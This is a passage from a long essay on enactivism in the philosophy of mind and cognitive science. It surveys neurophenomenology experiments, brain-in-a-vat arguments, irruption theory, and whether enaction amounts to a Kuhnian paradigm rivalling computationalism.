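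Thompson says that the gap is "no longer absolute", because both descriptions refer to something alive. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, likewise call the living and the lived body two sides of the same coin. They use Robert Hanna and Thompson's earlier version of the problem, which has three terms: consciousness, the animate body with its own point of view, and the body as an object of natural science. The animate body is supposed to connect the other two.

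This makes the two sides easier to compare. The lived hand and the living hand both reach, tire and have a left and a right, whereas a thought, as Descartes described it, has no location. But "lived" already means "experienced", so one can still ask why a living body should also be a lived one. A yeast cell is alive, and few people think it feels anything. Stapleton and Froese answer that any genuine agent must live its body affectively, although it need not have an explicit sense of being a subject. They add that having a nervous system makes a difference in kind. If they are right, experience starts with agency, but that would not explain why agents have experience.

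### Why seeing differs from hearing

The philosophers Susan Hurley and Noë split the explanatory gap in two. The comparative gap concerns why a certain brain process goes with seeing rather than hearing, and the absolute gap concerns why it goes with any experience at all. Hurley and Noë claimed to address only the comparative gap, and here sensorimotor enactivists have a good answer. When people shut their eyes, they stop seeing a ringing phone but still hear it. When they turn their heads, the phone moves across their field of view, while its sound changes in a different way. Thompson argues that if seeing consists in practical mastery of the visual changes, there is no further question of why those changes go with seeing, whereas one can always ask why activity in a patch of brain does. The Compiègne experiments give this answer some support, because people using the single light sensor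 came to attend to the space around them instead of the vibration on the finger.

O'Regan, Noë and Myin tried to close the absolute gap as well. They compared seeing a book on the table with merely knowing that there is a book in the next room. Blinking or leaning changes how the book on the table affects the eyes, a feature they call bodiliness. If that book suddenly moved, it would also draw the perceiver's attention, a feature they call grabbiness. The book in the next room has neither feature. In their view, the book on the table feels really present because the perceiver grasps these two facts about it.

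Thompson has two objections to O'Regan and Noë's account of perception. They had said that a missile guidance system masters the ways its input changes as it tracks an aircraft. Thompson's first objection is that only an observer credits the missile with this mastery, because the missile doesn't maintain itself and so has no point of view. He would add autonomy to the account. His second objection is that the account explains how an object such as a book is available to the perceiver, but not what makes the seeing feel like the perceiver's own.

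In an example from Block, someone deep in conversation suddenly notices a drill that has been rattling outside for some time. O'Regan and Noë hold that this person did not hear the drill until they noticed it. Thompson thinks they heard it all along in the background, and that its pull on their attention grew until they turned to it. Ordinary questioning can't settle this, because asking someone about the drill makes them notice it. Thompson concludes that the account of bodily self-awareness needs more work, so he narrows the absolute gap less than the comparative one.

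### Reports and brain recordings

In 1996 Varela proposed neurophenomenology, in which scientists study experience and the brain together so that findings about each can correct the account of the other. *Neurophenomenology* (Lutz and Thompson, 2003) explains the method and describes a 2002 study by Antoine Lutz, Varela and colleagues.

The study dealt with a familiar nuisance. If a person sees the same picture many times, their brain responds differently each time, and researchers usually average the differences away as noise. Lutz's team suspected that much of the variation came from the person's state of mind when the picture appeared. They worked with four people, as follows:

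1. Each person practised the task many times while attending to how the experience unfolded as well as to what they saw. The researchers asked open questions, such as what the person had felt before and after the image appeared.
2. From these descriptions, the participants worked out their own stable categories for their states of mind.
3. In the recorded trials, a participant looked at a pattern of dots for seven seconds. The pattern then changed slightly, so that the two eyes received different images and a three-dimensional shape gradually emerged.
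4. The participant pressed a button as soon as the shape was complete, then briefly reported the experience using the categories from the training.
5. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity throughout.

The researchers grouped the trials by what people had reported.

| Group of trials | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| Steady readiness | They were ready and "present", and the shape came with a feeling of continuity or confirmation |
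| Fragmented readiness | They had tried to be ready but were tired or slightly distracted, and the shape came as a small surprise |
| Spontaneous unreadiness (two people) | The shape interrupted them in the middle of a thought |
| Self-induced unreadiness (the other two) | They had distracted themselves on purpose, for instance by fantasising or making plans |

One participant also described a state of open attention without active preparation, which the researchers treated as a further group.

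They then looked for synchrony between electrodes. Two brain rhythms are synchronous when one keeps a steady lead over the other. Let θ be the difference between the points the two rhythms have reached in their cycles. Varela's laboratory had developed a measure of how constant this difference is:

synchrony = √[ (mean of cos θ)² + (mean of sin θ)² ]

The result is 1 if one rhythm always leads the other by the same amount, and close to 0 if the lead varies at random.

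Lutz and Thompson illustrate the results with one participant, who had 154 trials of steady readiness and 38 of spontaneous unreadiness. On the ready trials, signals from electrodes over the front of the head synchronized early and on average stayed synchronized, and the participant pressed the button after about 300 milliseconds. On the unready trials, there was no stable synchrony before the shape appeared. When it appeared, synchrony between the front and back of the head broke down widely, a frontal pattern formed only slowly, and the participant took about 600 milliseconds to press the button. In all four participants, energy in the gamma band (30 to 70 cycles a second) rose before the shape appeared, but only on trials when they were prepared. The details of the synchrony differed between participants but stayed much the same for each one over several days.

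The reports therefore revealed a real difference that averaging would have hidden. The brain recordings differed before the shape appeared, so the reports reflected something about participants' earlier state, even though participants reported after pressing the button and may have partly inferred from a slow response that they had been unprepared. The study demonstrates the method, but with four participants it can't show how common these patterns are. It also leaves open how much the training contributed, since the researchers didn't compare these reports with quick readiness ratings from untrained people.

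Later studies have applied the method to subtler experiences, but their samples are also small. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Neurophenomenology* describes how researchers asked experienced meditators to enter a "selfless" state inside a brain scanner. The meditators rated their success from 1 to 3, the researchers discarded the attempts rated 1, and the meditators then described the experience in their own words over an intercom. In *Mindfulness-induced selflessness*, the researchers sorted the descriptions into three categories and found differences in brain activity between the four people who reported a lack of ownership and six others. Those four were also the most experienced meditators, so years of practice might explain the differences in both brain activity and reports.

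### Can private experience be data?

Rupert thinks any attempt to build a science on lived experience faces a dilemma. If experiences are private, only one person can observe each of them, but science needs data that anyone can check. If the data are verbal reports, button presses and reaction times, anyone can check them, but orthodox cognitive scientists already use such data and needn't give them special authority.

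There are also good reasons to distrust reports of experience. In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who had chosen the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, and the shoppers strongly favoured the one furthest to the right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and none mentioned its position. Lutz and Thompson reply that these shoppers were making claims about what had caused their choice, which nobody can observe by introspection, whereas a report such as "I was distracted" describes a state of mind without explaining it. The reply is fair, but a description can also be wrong, and Lutz and Thompson agree that training doesn't make anyone infallible.

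They also answer the objection that training changes the experience it is supposed to reveal. A person who learns to taste wine has different experiences from a beginner, and may therefore notice what the beginner was missing. This is plausible, though a trained taster may also find flavours because they were trained to expect them. In the 2002 study, reaction times and brain recordings gave the researchers an independent check.

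The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed treating reports as evidence of how things seem to people, while staying neutral about whether they are accurate. He called this heterophenomenology, or phenomenology from the outside. Thompson has long opposed it, and in *Reply to Commentaries* (2011) he lists it among the main differences between Dennett's work and his own. Lutz and Thompson think the method is too limited if it excludes training, and hard to distinguish from their own if it includes training. Dennett could readily accept the second option, and the 2002 study fits it well because everything the researchers analysed was public. Neurophenomenology remains a useful way of collecting data despite Rupert's dilemma, but a computationalist could use it too.

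Varela had hoped for more than useful data, and Lutz and Thompson wanted descriptions of experience precise enough to express in the same mathematical terms as brain activity, so that each could be used to predict the other. *Neurophenomenology revisited*, a 2015 review, still lists the lack of such formal models among the programme's main challenges.

### Building a vat for a brain

If the brain alone produces experience, the rest of the body matters only as life support. Many philosophers find this view natural when they imagine a brain in a vat, which surgeons have removed from someone's body, kept alive in a tank of nutrients and wired to a computer that supplies exactly the signals its nerves would normally receive. They suppose the brain would notice no difference. In *Embodiment or Envatment?*, a chapter of the book that Stewart's chapter opens, Cosmelli and Thompson (2010) ask what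 engineers would have to build.

A brain in a vat would need a blood supply. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of the energy the body gets from oxygen. When one region becomes more active, more blood has to flow there, so a pump working at a constant rate would fail.

The brain also regulates its own fuel supply. It causes glands above the kidneys to release hormones that raise the level of sugar in the blood, and one of them, cortisol, also acts on the brain. A brain in a vat would have to control parts of the apparatus that in turn affected it. Cosmelli and Thompson also cite the neuroscientists Antonio Damasio and Jaak Panksepp, who hold that a basic sense of self depends on the brain's continual monitoring and regulation of the body. A brain in a vat could have this sense only if the vat had inner conditions for it to monitor and regulate.

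Finally, the computer would have to reproduce the input from the senses. The signals in the optic nerve change with every eye movement, so the computer would have to respond to each command the brain sent to eye muscles it no longer had. The body's anatomy also shapes sensory signals. When researchers let young ferrets hear through simulated adult ears, they found that developmental changes in how the brain codes the direction of sounds came entirely from the growth of the ears and head.

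Cosmelli and Thompson conclude that a working vat for a disembodied brain would be a surrogate body, both regulating the brain and being regulated by it. They propose that a whole living system, never the brain alone, makes experience possible. They say that anyone who rejects this hypothesis must also reject the enactive position.

Cosmelli and Thompson's argument is strongest about life support. In 2019, Yale researchers restored some cell functions in pigs' brains four hours after death, but they needed a system that pumped artificial blood in pulses. They also used drugs to suppress nerve activity and saw none of the organised electrical activity that goes with consciousness, so the experiment doesn't test the philosophical claim. Cosmelli and Thompson are less convincing about the senses. They find it hard to imagine a computer imitating a moving body and infer that the brain would need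 a real one. But a very good simulation would supply the same signals, and dreamers have vivid experiences with almost no input from their eyes.

Block had already objected to earlier arguments of this kind. A film in a cinema depends on the electricity supply, but the supply isn't part of the film. In the same way, the body may help to cause experience without being part of it. Block proposes that the core of an experience is the part of the brain's activity that distinguishes that experience from others.

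Cosmelli and Thompson reply that nobody knows how to draw this line in a living brain. A projectionist can replace mains power with a generator without changing the film, but any change in nerve cells alters blood flow and chemistry, which then alter the nerve cells. So one can't change the brain while keeping the rest of the body constant. They infer that even the core of experience may include processes outside the brain.

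This shows how hard it is to separate cause from constitution, but not that the body helps constitute experience. The heart and lungs depend on each other just as closely, yet we can still tell pumping blood from exchanging gases. What someone sees can also apparently change before much has changed in the rest of the body. Lutz's participants saw a new shape within about a third of a second, while local blood flow takes several seconds to peak and cortisol takes minutes to act. The background feeling of being a bodily self is a better candidate for an experience that the body helps constitute, because it changes slowly and concerns the body's own condition.

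A functionalist could accept the surrogate body. Cosmelli and Thompson allow the engineers to use synthetic blood vessels, so what matters about the vat is what it does. Enactivists would add that the vat has to be autonomous, but Rupert thinks they still face the functionalists' difficulties. An organism keeps its identity while its matter changes, so enactivists too have to explain how a pattern that different materials could realise relates to the physical processes that realise it at any moment.

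### What the enactive answer leaves open

Rupert points out that even if experience helps to keep organisms alive, that doesn't explain why an apple tastes the way it does and not some other way. He complains that people who worry about the hard problem make no progress on it by becoming enactivists, though he doesn't recommend worrying about it.

Enactivists partly agree. Cosmelli and Thompson set the hard problem aside in a note. Varela called neurophenomenology a "methodological remedy for the hard problem". Lutz and Thompson read him as declining to answer the question as philosophers pose it, because he thought the opposition between the mental and the physical was part of the trouble. Lutz and Thompson use "explanatory gap" for the practical problem of connecting descriptions of experience with descriptions of the brain. They hope to bridge that gap, but say they have only proposed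 a way of working towards it.

It is reasonable to reject a badly posed question, but the mind-body problem can be restated without Descartes' categories: "Why is this living body also a lived one?" That question is no easier to answer. Neither enaction nor the computational theory passes Stewart's test if it requires an explanation of experience, but both pass if it requires only an account of how minds can be real and natural without being separate from bodies.

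A review in *Constructivist Foundations* of the book edited by Stewart and colleagues makes a different criticism, calling enaction an "incomplete paradigm for consciousness science" in its title. The reviewer thought many of the chapters made progress but did not add up to a coherent framework, and suggested that by embracing phenomenology, enactivism might have stopped being a theory of cognition. An enactivist would answer that cognition and experience are aspects of one activity, so a theory of one has to cover the other. This is a fair statement of the aim, but the study of the dots shows how far apart the two can remain in practice, since the researchers learned when people felt ready and how quickly they responded, but not why readiness feels like anything.

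### Does experience make a difference to the body?

If nerve signals fully explain the movements of someone getting up to make tea, their experience of wanting tea seems to make no difference. In *Irruption Theory*, Froese (2023) thinks that enactivists haven't escaped this problem. They identify value with the activity of the whole organism rather than with one part of the brain, but an observer can describe that activity without mentioning value. Froese wants motivations to make a difference as motivations, but he leaves an account of experience itself for later work.

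In *Inter-brain desynchronization in social interaction*, Froese, Loh and Putri (2024) state the theory's three assumptions, which are that an agent's motivations affect the material processes behind its behaviour, that nobody can measure how, and that those processes don't completely determine the behaviour. Froese argues from these that when motivations affect the processes, an observer who measures only the body will see an unpredictable event, which he calls an irruption. The more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis should determine it. He adds that the body must be able to amplify these small disturbances and respond to them in a way that suits the situation, since otherwise they would only make people clumsy.

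Unpredictability has a standard measure, entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

*p* is the probability of each pattern of activity, and the sum runs over all the patterns. If a group of nerve cells shows four patterns equally often, its entropy is 2 bits. If it shows one of them 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, the entropy falls to about 0.85 bits. Froese therefore expects the brain's entropy to rise when a person is more involved in what they are doing, and he cites evidence that it rises with cognition and consciousness. The sequel, *Irruption and Absorption*, adds that perception should have the opposite effect to action, because in perceiving, the mind takes up differences from the body instead of introducing them.

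The 2024 paper applies this to pairs of people. Froese and colleagues predict that greater personal involvement will, on average, make synchrony between two people's brains lower than it would otherwise be, whereas many researchers who record two brains at once expect synchrony to rise as the people engage more closely. They illustrated the idea with a simulation in which each "brain" consisted of ten oscillators that tended to synchronize with one another and, more weakly, with those of the other brain. The average correlation between the two brains was 0.32 when the oscillators' natural frequencies lay between 39 and 41, and 0.045 when the range was widened to between 30 and 50.

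The simulation shows that oscillators with more varied rhythms are harder to synchronise, which would be true whatever caused the variety. The researchers widened the range of rhythms by hand to represent involvement, so the result doesn't show whether involvement has this effect in people. They offer it only as a proof of concept.

Some existing results seem to conflict with the theory. Froese and colleagues expect involvement to reduce synchrony within a single brain as well. But in the study of the dots, participants showed stable frontal synchrony when they had actively prepared for a trial, and much less when their minds had wandered. In 2006 Mark Churchland and colleagues reported that when monkeys prepared to reach for a target, activity in the brain area that plans movements varied less from one trial to the next. Froese could answer that irruptions occur when an agent switches from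 one state to another, and that a steady state of attention follows. That would make the theory more specific and easier to test.

It is harder to show that any extra unpredictability comes from motivation. A double pendulum is very hard to predict but has no motives, and a brain that works harder might also run through more patterns for ordinary physical reasons. That explanation is difficult to exclude if, as irruption theory assumes, nobody can measure how motivations act. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) adopts the theory as an account of how consciousness could have physical effects, but does not test it. A useful experiment would vary how much people care about the result while keeping their movements and effort the same. Even if entropy clearly rose, a computationalist could still say that caring is itself a state of the brain.

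## Whether enaction is a rival paradigm

A computationalist who can redescribe caring as a state of the brain can redescribe most enactive findings in a similar way, and enactivists can do the same with computationalist findings. It therefore matters what kind of contest this is. The 2010 book's subtitle uses the phrase "new paradigm". The historian Thomas Kuhn made the term "paradigm" famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), where it was part of a fairly specific account of how sciences change.

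### How one paradigm replaces another

Kuhn thought scientists learn their trade from examples more than from rules. A paradigm, in his narrower sense, is an achievement so impressive that other scientists model their own work on it. He also used the word for the whole set of methods, concepts and standards that a scientific community comes to share in this way. Most research is then "normal science", in which scientists solve the puzzles that the paradigm raises. If a scientist fails to solve one, colleagues usually blame the scientist rather than the paradigm.

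Every paradigm has anomalies, results that are hard to explain, and scientists tolerate most of them. A crisis begins when the anomalies are so persistent and central that specialists lose confidence in the paradigm. Even then they keep it until they have another to replace it. The new paradigm changes what the main terms mean, which problems matter and what counts as solving them, so supporters of the two often talk past each other.

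The computational theory itself replaced behaviourism. As Gonçalves recounts, behaviourists such as John Watson and B. F. Skinner confined psychology to observable stimuli and responses, and for some decades they pushed memory, planning and imagination to its margins. A typical experiment showed that a rat presses a lever more often if pressing it brings food. But in 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let rats wander through a maze for ten days without a reward. When food appeared at the end on the eleventh day, the rats' errors soon fell to about the level of rats that had always found food there. They had apparently learned the maze without being rewarded for it.

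Behaviourists had answers to this, but language gave them more trouble. In 1959 Chomsky argued that Skinner's terms lost their exact laboratory meaning when he applied them to speech. By then Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had also provided an alternative by writing a computer program that proved theorems in logic. The new generation of psychologists began to study planning by asking what steps a program would need to go through.

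Kuhn took his examples mostly from physics, astronomy and chemistry, and he left open whether the social sciences had paradigms. Some historians also doubt that behaviourism was ever as dominant as the story of its replacement suggests. Still, enactivists hope to bring about a similar change.

### The case for a revolution

Hutto and Myin opened their 2013 book by announcing that revolution was "yet again, in the air". Enactivists usually argue for a revolution by starting with something that a science of cognition ought to explain. Thompson starts with experience, Di Paolo and his colleagues with the life of a body that has needs and can suffer, and Hutto and Myin with the question of how content could arise in nature. The argument is then that computationalists can't explain this with their own tools, while enactivists can either explain it or show that the problem never arises, so cognitive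 scientists should eventually adopt enactivism. Hutto and Myin add that a theory without inner representations is simpler.

Russell Meyer and Nick Brancazio, two philosophers sympathetic to enaction, replied in 2022 that computationalism's failure to explain consciousness can't start a crisis, because a failure threatens a paradigm only if the scientists working in it regard the problem as theirs. The computationalist Zenon Pylyshyn, for example, thought that consciousness might not be a matter for cognitive science. Meyer and Brancazio say that blaming computationalists for not explaining it is like calling a car defective because it can't fly. They also think a preference for simpler theories has never been enough to replace a working one.

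This reply is less decisive than it looks, because a behaviourist in 1950 could have said the same about planning and imagination, which behaviourists excluded from psychology but which became part of it within twenty years. But cognitive psychologists brought them back with experiments and programs that worked, and merely complaining about the omission would have achieved little. Thirty-two years after *The Embodied Mind*, Ward conceded in *Utopian and Scientific Enactivism* that the revolution many enactivists had hoped for "has not materialised".

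### Models that handle the data better

According to Rupert's review of the 2010 book, a paradigm shift would require enactivists to explain how the processes they describe in metaphors work physically, and then show that their models fit the data better than detailed computational models do.

One contributor to the book, for instance, writes that a child at play begins to detach meanings from situations, and Rupert asks how. A two-year-old might hold a banana to her ear and talk into it. In 1987 the psychologist Alan Leslie proposed that a child who pretends copies an ordinary representation and keeps the copy apart from her beliefs, so that she doesn't come to believe that bananas are telephones. The proposal may be wrong, but it specifies a mechanism, and researchers can ask which children should lack it and what else those children should be unable to do. An enactive account of pretending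 would have to be at least as specific.

The best candidates for such models come from a neighbouring programme, which describes behaviour with equations for change over time. If people wag their two index fingers in parallel, like windscreen wipers, and gradually speed up, the fingers suddenly switch to moving as mirror images. Hermann Haken, Scott Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this in 1985. Let φ be the difference between the points that the two fingers have reached in their cycles, so that φ is 0° for the mirror pattern and 180° for the parallel one:

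dφ/d*t* = −*a* sin φ − 2*b* sin 2φ

The ratio *b*/*a* falls as the fingers speed up. For a small disturbance ε of the parallel pattern, the equation reduces to dε/d*t* = (*a* − 4*b*)ε. The disturbance dies away if *b*/*a* is above ¼, but below ¼ it grows and the fingers switch. With *a* = 1, it dies away fifteen times more slowly at *b* = 0.3 than at *b* = 1. People should therefore take longer to recover from a nudge when they are close to switching, and experimenters who nudged people's fingers found that they did. In 1990 Richard Schmidt and colleagues found the same switch in pairs of people who swung their legs while watching each other.

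This is a precise model with a confirmed prediction. It makes no use of representations, but it is compatible with them. In 2001 Franz Mechsner and colleagues had people turn one palm up, so that movements that looked symmetrical now required different muscles in the two hands. People still drifted into the pattern that looked symmetrical, and the researchers concluded that we control such movements by representing what we are going to perceive. Rupert complained that this style of modelling had a narrow range, and he saw little progress on holding a conversation or analysing a set of data. Computer programs have since become good at both. That doesn't show how people do these things, but it raises the standard that a rival has to meet.

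Meyer and Brancazio doubt that anyone could meet Rupert's condition, because each side decides what needs explaining. Their example is a test in which a doll puts a toy in one place and leaves, and a second doll moves it. Asked where the first doll will look, children under four usually name the new place, and older children the old one. Many psychologists conclude that the younger children can't yet work out what someone else believes. Hutto and the philosopher Shaun Gallagher think that even small children understand other people directly in everyday dealings, and that the test also requires skill in giving reasons for what people do, which children learn from conversation and stories. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks this isn't an explanation at all, because it leaves out what happens in the head. Meyer and Brancazio find both accounts adequate by the standards of the people who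 hold them.

They are probably right that no single experiment will convert Carruthers or Gallagher, but evidence can still count against particular versions of a theory. If the ability to understand false beliefs simply matured at about four, the adult signers in Managua shouldn't have struggled with stories about false beliefs.

### A philosophy of nature

Meyer and Brancazio would rather that enactivists stopped trying to win. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

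1. A paradigm shift needs a crisis, and computational cognitive science isn't in one. Its researchers keep finding new problems and solving them.
2. They do disagree about what a representation is, but Kuhn held that scientists can share a paradigm without agreeing on its definitions.
3. Psychologists have recently failed to reproduce many published results, but they mostly blame research methods for this, and not the idea that minds compute.
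4. Claims that enaction explains things better, or is obvious to anyone who looks carefully, depend on assumptions that only enactivists share.
5. Enaction is therefore best understood as a "philosophy of nature".

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith used the phrase "philosophy of nature" in 2001 for a school of biology that, like Stewart, denied that genes play the leading part in an organism's development. A philosophy of nature uses the results of several sciences to describe what the world must be like if they are all right. It can have its own concepts, and it has value even if no scientist changes an experiment because of it. Gallagher applied the idea to enactivism in 2017. He imagined a robot whose parts come from separate teams. Each part works well alone, but the robot moves clumsily because nobody has thought about how the parts interact. He feared that theories of the mind would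 fit together just as badly.

Stewart's work fits this description rather well. Stewart asked whether the body "remembers" measles in the same sense that a rat remembers a maze, a question that ought to be asked even though an immunologist can study immune memory without caring about the answer.

Meyer and Brancazio went further in a second paper, the subject of the first session of CLEA's 2024 online seminar series, *The Future of Enactivism*. They divided enactivism into a "utopian" project, which builds the philosophy of nature, and a "scientific" one, which contributes to research and may borrow freely from non-enactive approaches. Part of their case concerns Brooks, whom enactivists like to claim as an ally. Ward reports their point that Brooks's robotics had computational elements and that he cared little for most enactive ideas. If Brooks could change his field without the rest of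 enactivism, other scientists have less reason to adopt it.

Several enactivists objected to the division. Van Es (2023), in *Scientific Enactivism and the Theory-Practice Dialectic*, thinks it hides how theory and practice shape each other. Sanches de Oliveira (2023), in *The Point is to Change the World*, accepts it as an outside view of enactivism but argues that enactivists have reasons to resist it. Ward, in the fullest reply, agrees that enactivists have spent too long on the big picture and should now offer detailed models and experiments. But *The Embodied Mind* held that our experience, our idea of ourselves and our science of the mind keep changing one another, and anyone who believes this can't keep the two projects permanently apart.

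Ward's reply also removes a weakness in the proposal. If no scientific result could count against a philosophy of nature, it would be hard to tell a good one from a bad one. On Ward's view, scientific results gradually reshape a philosophy of nature, so it can fail. The proposal is still a retreat from what Stewart wanted. He meant enaction to be the framework in which linguists and neuroscientists work, whereas a philosophy of nature can succeed even if they never hear of it.

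### Peace terms

Gonçalves goes further than Meyer and Brancazio and denies that the two sides need to conflict. Following Egan, he treats representational content as a label that scientists apply, and he accommodates functionalism and computation in similar ways.

He points out that enactivists define a living thing by its organisation, not its materials, and that they stopped requiring even a physical boundary when they moved from autopoiesis to autonomy. He concludes that enaction is a kind of functionalism in which the function that matters is self-maintenance.

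Computation seems harder to accommodate, because Fodor held that there is no computation without representation. Gonçalves turns to the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini, who defines a computing mechanism by the rules it follows in processing its inputs, whatever those inputs mean. Piccinini also thinks that some things objectively have the function of computing. Gonçalves drops this requirement, using Joe Dewhurst's example of a chip that takes in two voltages and puts out one.

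| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | If 5 volts means "true" | If 0 volts means "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 5, 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 0, 5 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5, 5 | 5 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

On the first reading the chip computes "and", and on the second it computes "or". Nothing in the chip favours either reading, but an observer can't read just any function into it. No relabelling will make it compute "exactly one of the two is true", because that function is true in two cases and false in two, whereas the chip gives one output three times and the other once. Gonçalves thinks the same goes for brains. An observer who says that a brain computes is choosing a way to describe it, but the brain's causal structure limits the choice.

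These terms are reasonable, but few people on either side would accept them. Most computationalists think that the mind literally computes, regardless of the observer. Di Paolo and Thompson think that functionalists leave out precariousness, and calling self-maintenance a function doesn't answer their objection.

Two of Gonçalves's commitments are also in tension. He accepts Maturana's view that enzymes break down food whether or not anyone observes them, but that "providing energy" is an observer's description of the food. He also prefers autopoietic to sensorimotor enactivism because it explains how things can matter to the organism itself. If food provides energy only under an observer's description, it is hard to see why the same isn't true of sugar being good for a bacterium. Gonçalves could reply that both descriptions are useful and well constrained, as "and" is for the chip. Sense-making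 would then be no more real than computation, which Di Paolo, at least, wouldn't accept.

### Protecting a theory

Matthew Crippen's *Enactivism: Progressive, Pluralist—or Just Halfway Empiricism?* (2026) compares enactivism with several accounts of how science works, including Kuhn's. Karl Popper required a scientific theory to rule something out, so that an observation could refute it. Carl Hempel held that an explanation should let us derive the thing explained, usually with the help of general laws. Crippen finds that enactivism does not fit comfortably with Popper's, Hempel's or Kuhn's account.

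Enaction does better by the standard of Imre Lakatos, who thought that scientists are entitled to protect a core of principles from refutation. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within about a degree of the position Urbain Le Verrier had calculated, so protecting the core had led to a discovery. Le Verrier later proposed another unknown planet to explain a slight error in Mercury's predicted orbit, but nobody ever found it, and Einstein eventually explained the orbit without it.

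Enactivists have a protected core, such as the principle that cognition is a living being's own activity. Crippen complains that defending this core rarely leads them to new discoveries, as defending Newton's theory led astronomers to Neptune. He says they sometimes ignore anomalies, such as the representations that roboticists added to Brooks's designs. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, for example, built in Brooks's laboratory around 1990, stored the landmarks it passed and used them to find its way back. At other times, he says, they practice what William James called "halfway empiricism" and define their terms so that opposing views are excluded from the start. If cognition is defined as the self-regulation of a living thing, no achievement by a machine can count as evidence that cognition doesn't need life.

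An enactivist can fairly answer that computationalists do this too. Almost any orderly process in a brain will fit some computational description, so the bare claim that the mind computes is also hard to refute. But Lakatos's test applies to both, and computationalists do better on it. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that certain brain cells that release dopamine signal the error term of a learning algorithm, which is roughly the reward received minus the reward expected. This has a surprising consequence. If a monkey already expects juice after one picture, and a second picture is then added before the same juice, there is no error, so the cells should learn nothing about the second picture. In 2001 Schultz's group found that most of the cells didn't respond to it. Hutto and Myin could deny that the signal has content, but the prediction came from the algorithm.

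Crippen ends more generously than he begins, allowing that enactivism may count as a science, though with less authority than the word usually carries. He follows James and the philosopher Paul Feyerabend, who thought that working scientists seldom live up to official ideals of method. He also questions whether one consistent theory could ever explain something as complicated as the mind, since physicists use general relativity and quantum mechanics without having unified them. If he is right, Stewart and the computationalists were both wrong to think that cognitive science needs a single paradigm.

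### What success would look like

A prediction would help most if only one side made it. *Quantifying what is efficacious yet not observable* (Froese, 2025) proposes a "Participation Criterion", which requires any theory of how mind and brain are related to specify a measurable difference. Froese's own theory specifies a rise in the brain's entropy, but computationalists can explain such a rise too.

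Biology may offer cleaner tests. *From Autopoiesis to Symbiotic Entanglement* (Reynolds and Baedke, 2025) draws on research on metabolism and microbes to answer the charge that enactivists rely on speculation and old experiments. One possible test would be to take a bacterium that steers by its metabolism and give it an enzyme for digesting a sugar that its ancestors could never use. If value depends on what keeps the cell going now, the bacterium should start swimming towards that sugar with no change to its sensors, but if evolution has fixed what the cell treats as good, it should not. Swimming towards the sugar would support Di Paolo's account of value, though a computationalist could still say that the cell represents its own energy level.

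A model would count if it explained something like the child with the banana, or the woman planning her way round a closed bridge, and if its builders needed the idea of autonomy to make it work. For Kuhn, other enactivists would also have to treat it as the example to follow. They don't yet have such a model; the nearest is the bacterium in the sugar, and they disagree even about that. According to *Beyond Control* (2026), some see purposes as the core of the approach, while others expect mathematics to replace talk of purposes altogether.

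Enaction's success as a paradigm would be easiest to recognise if it changed how researchers in a field work. *Design for Autonomy* (2025) argues for using enactive principles in designing how people interact with computers. The study of social life has already changed. In 2013 Leonhard Schilbach and colleagues called for a "second-person neuroscience", in which people in experiments interact with one another instead of just looking at pictures of faces, and many laboratories now work this way. Enactivists had been asking for such experiments. But most of these laboratories still explain their results by what each brain represents or predicts, so they have adopted the experiments without the enactive paradigm.
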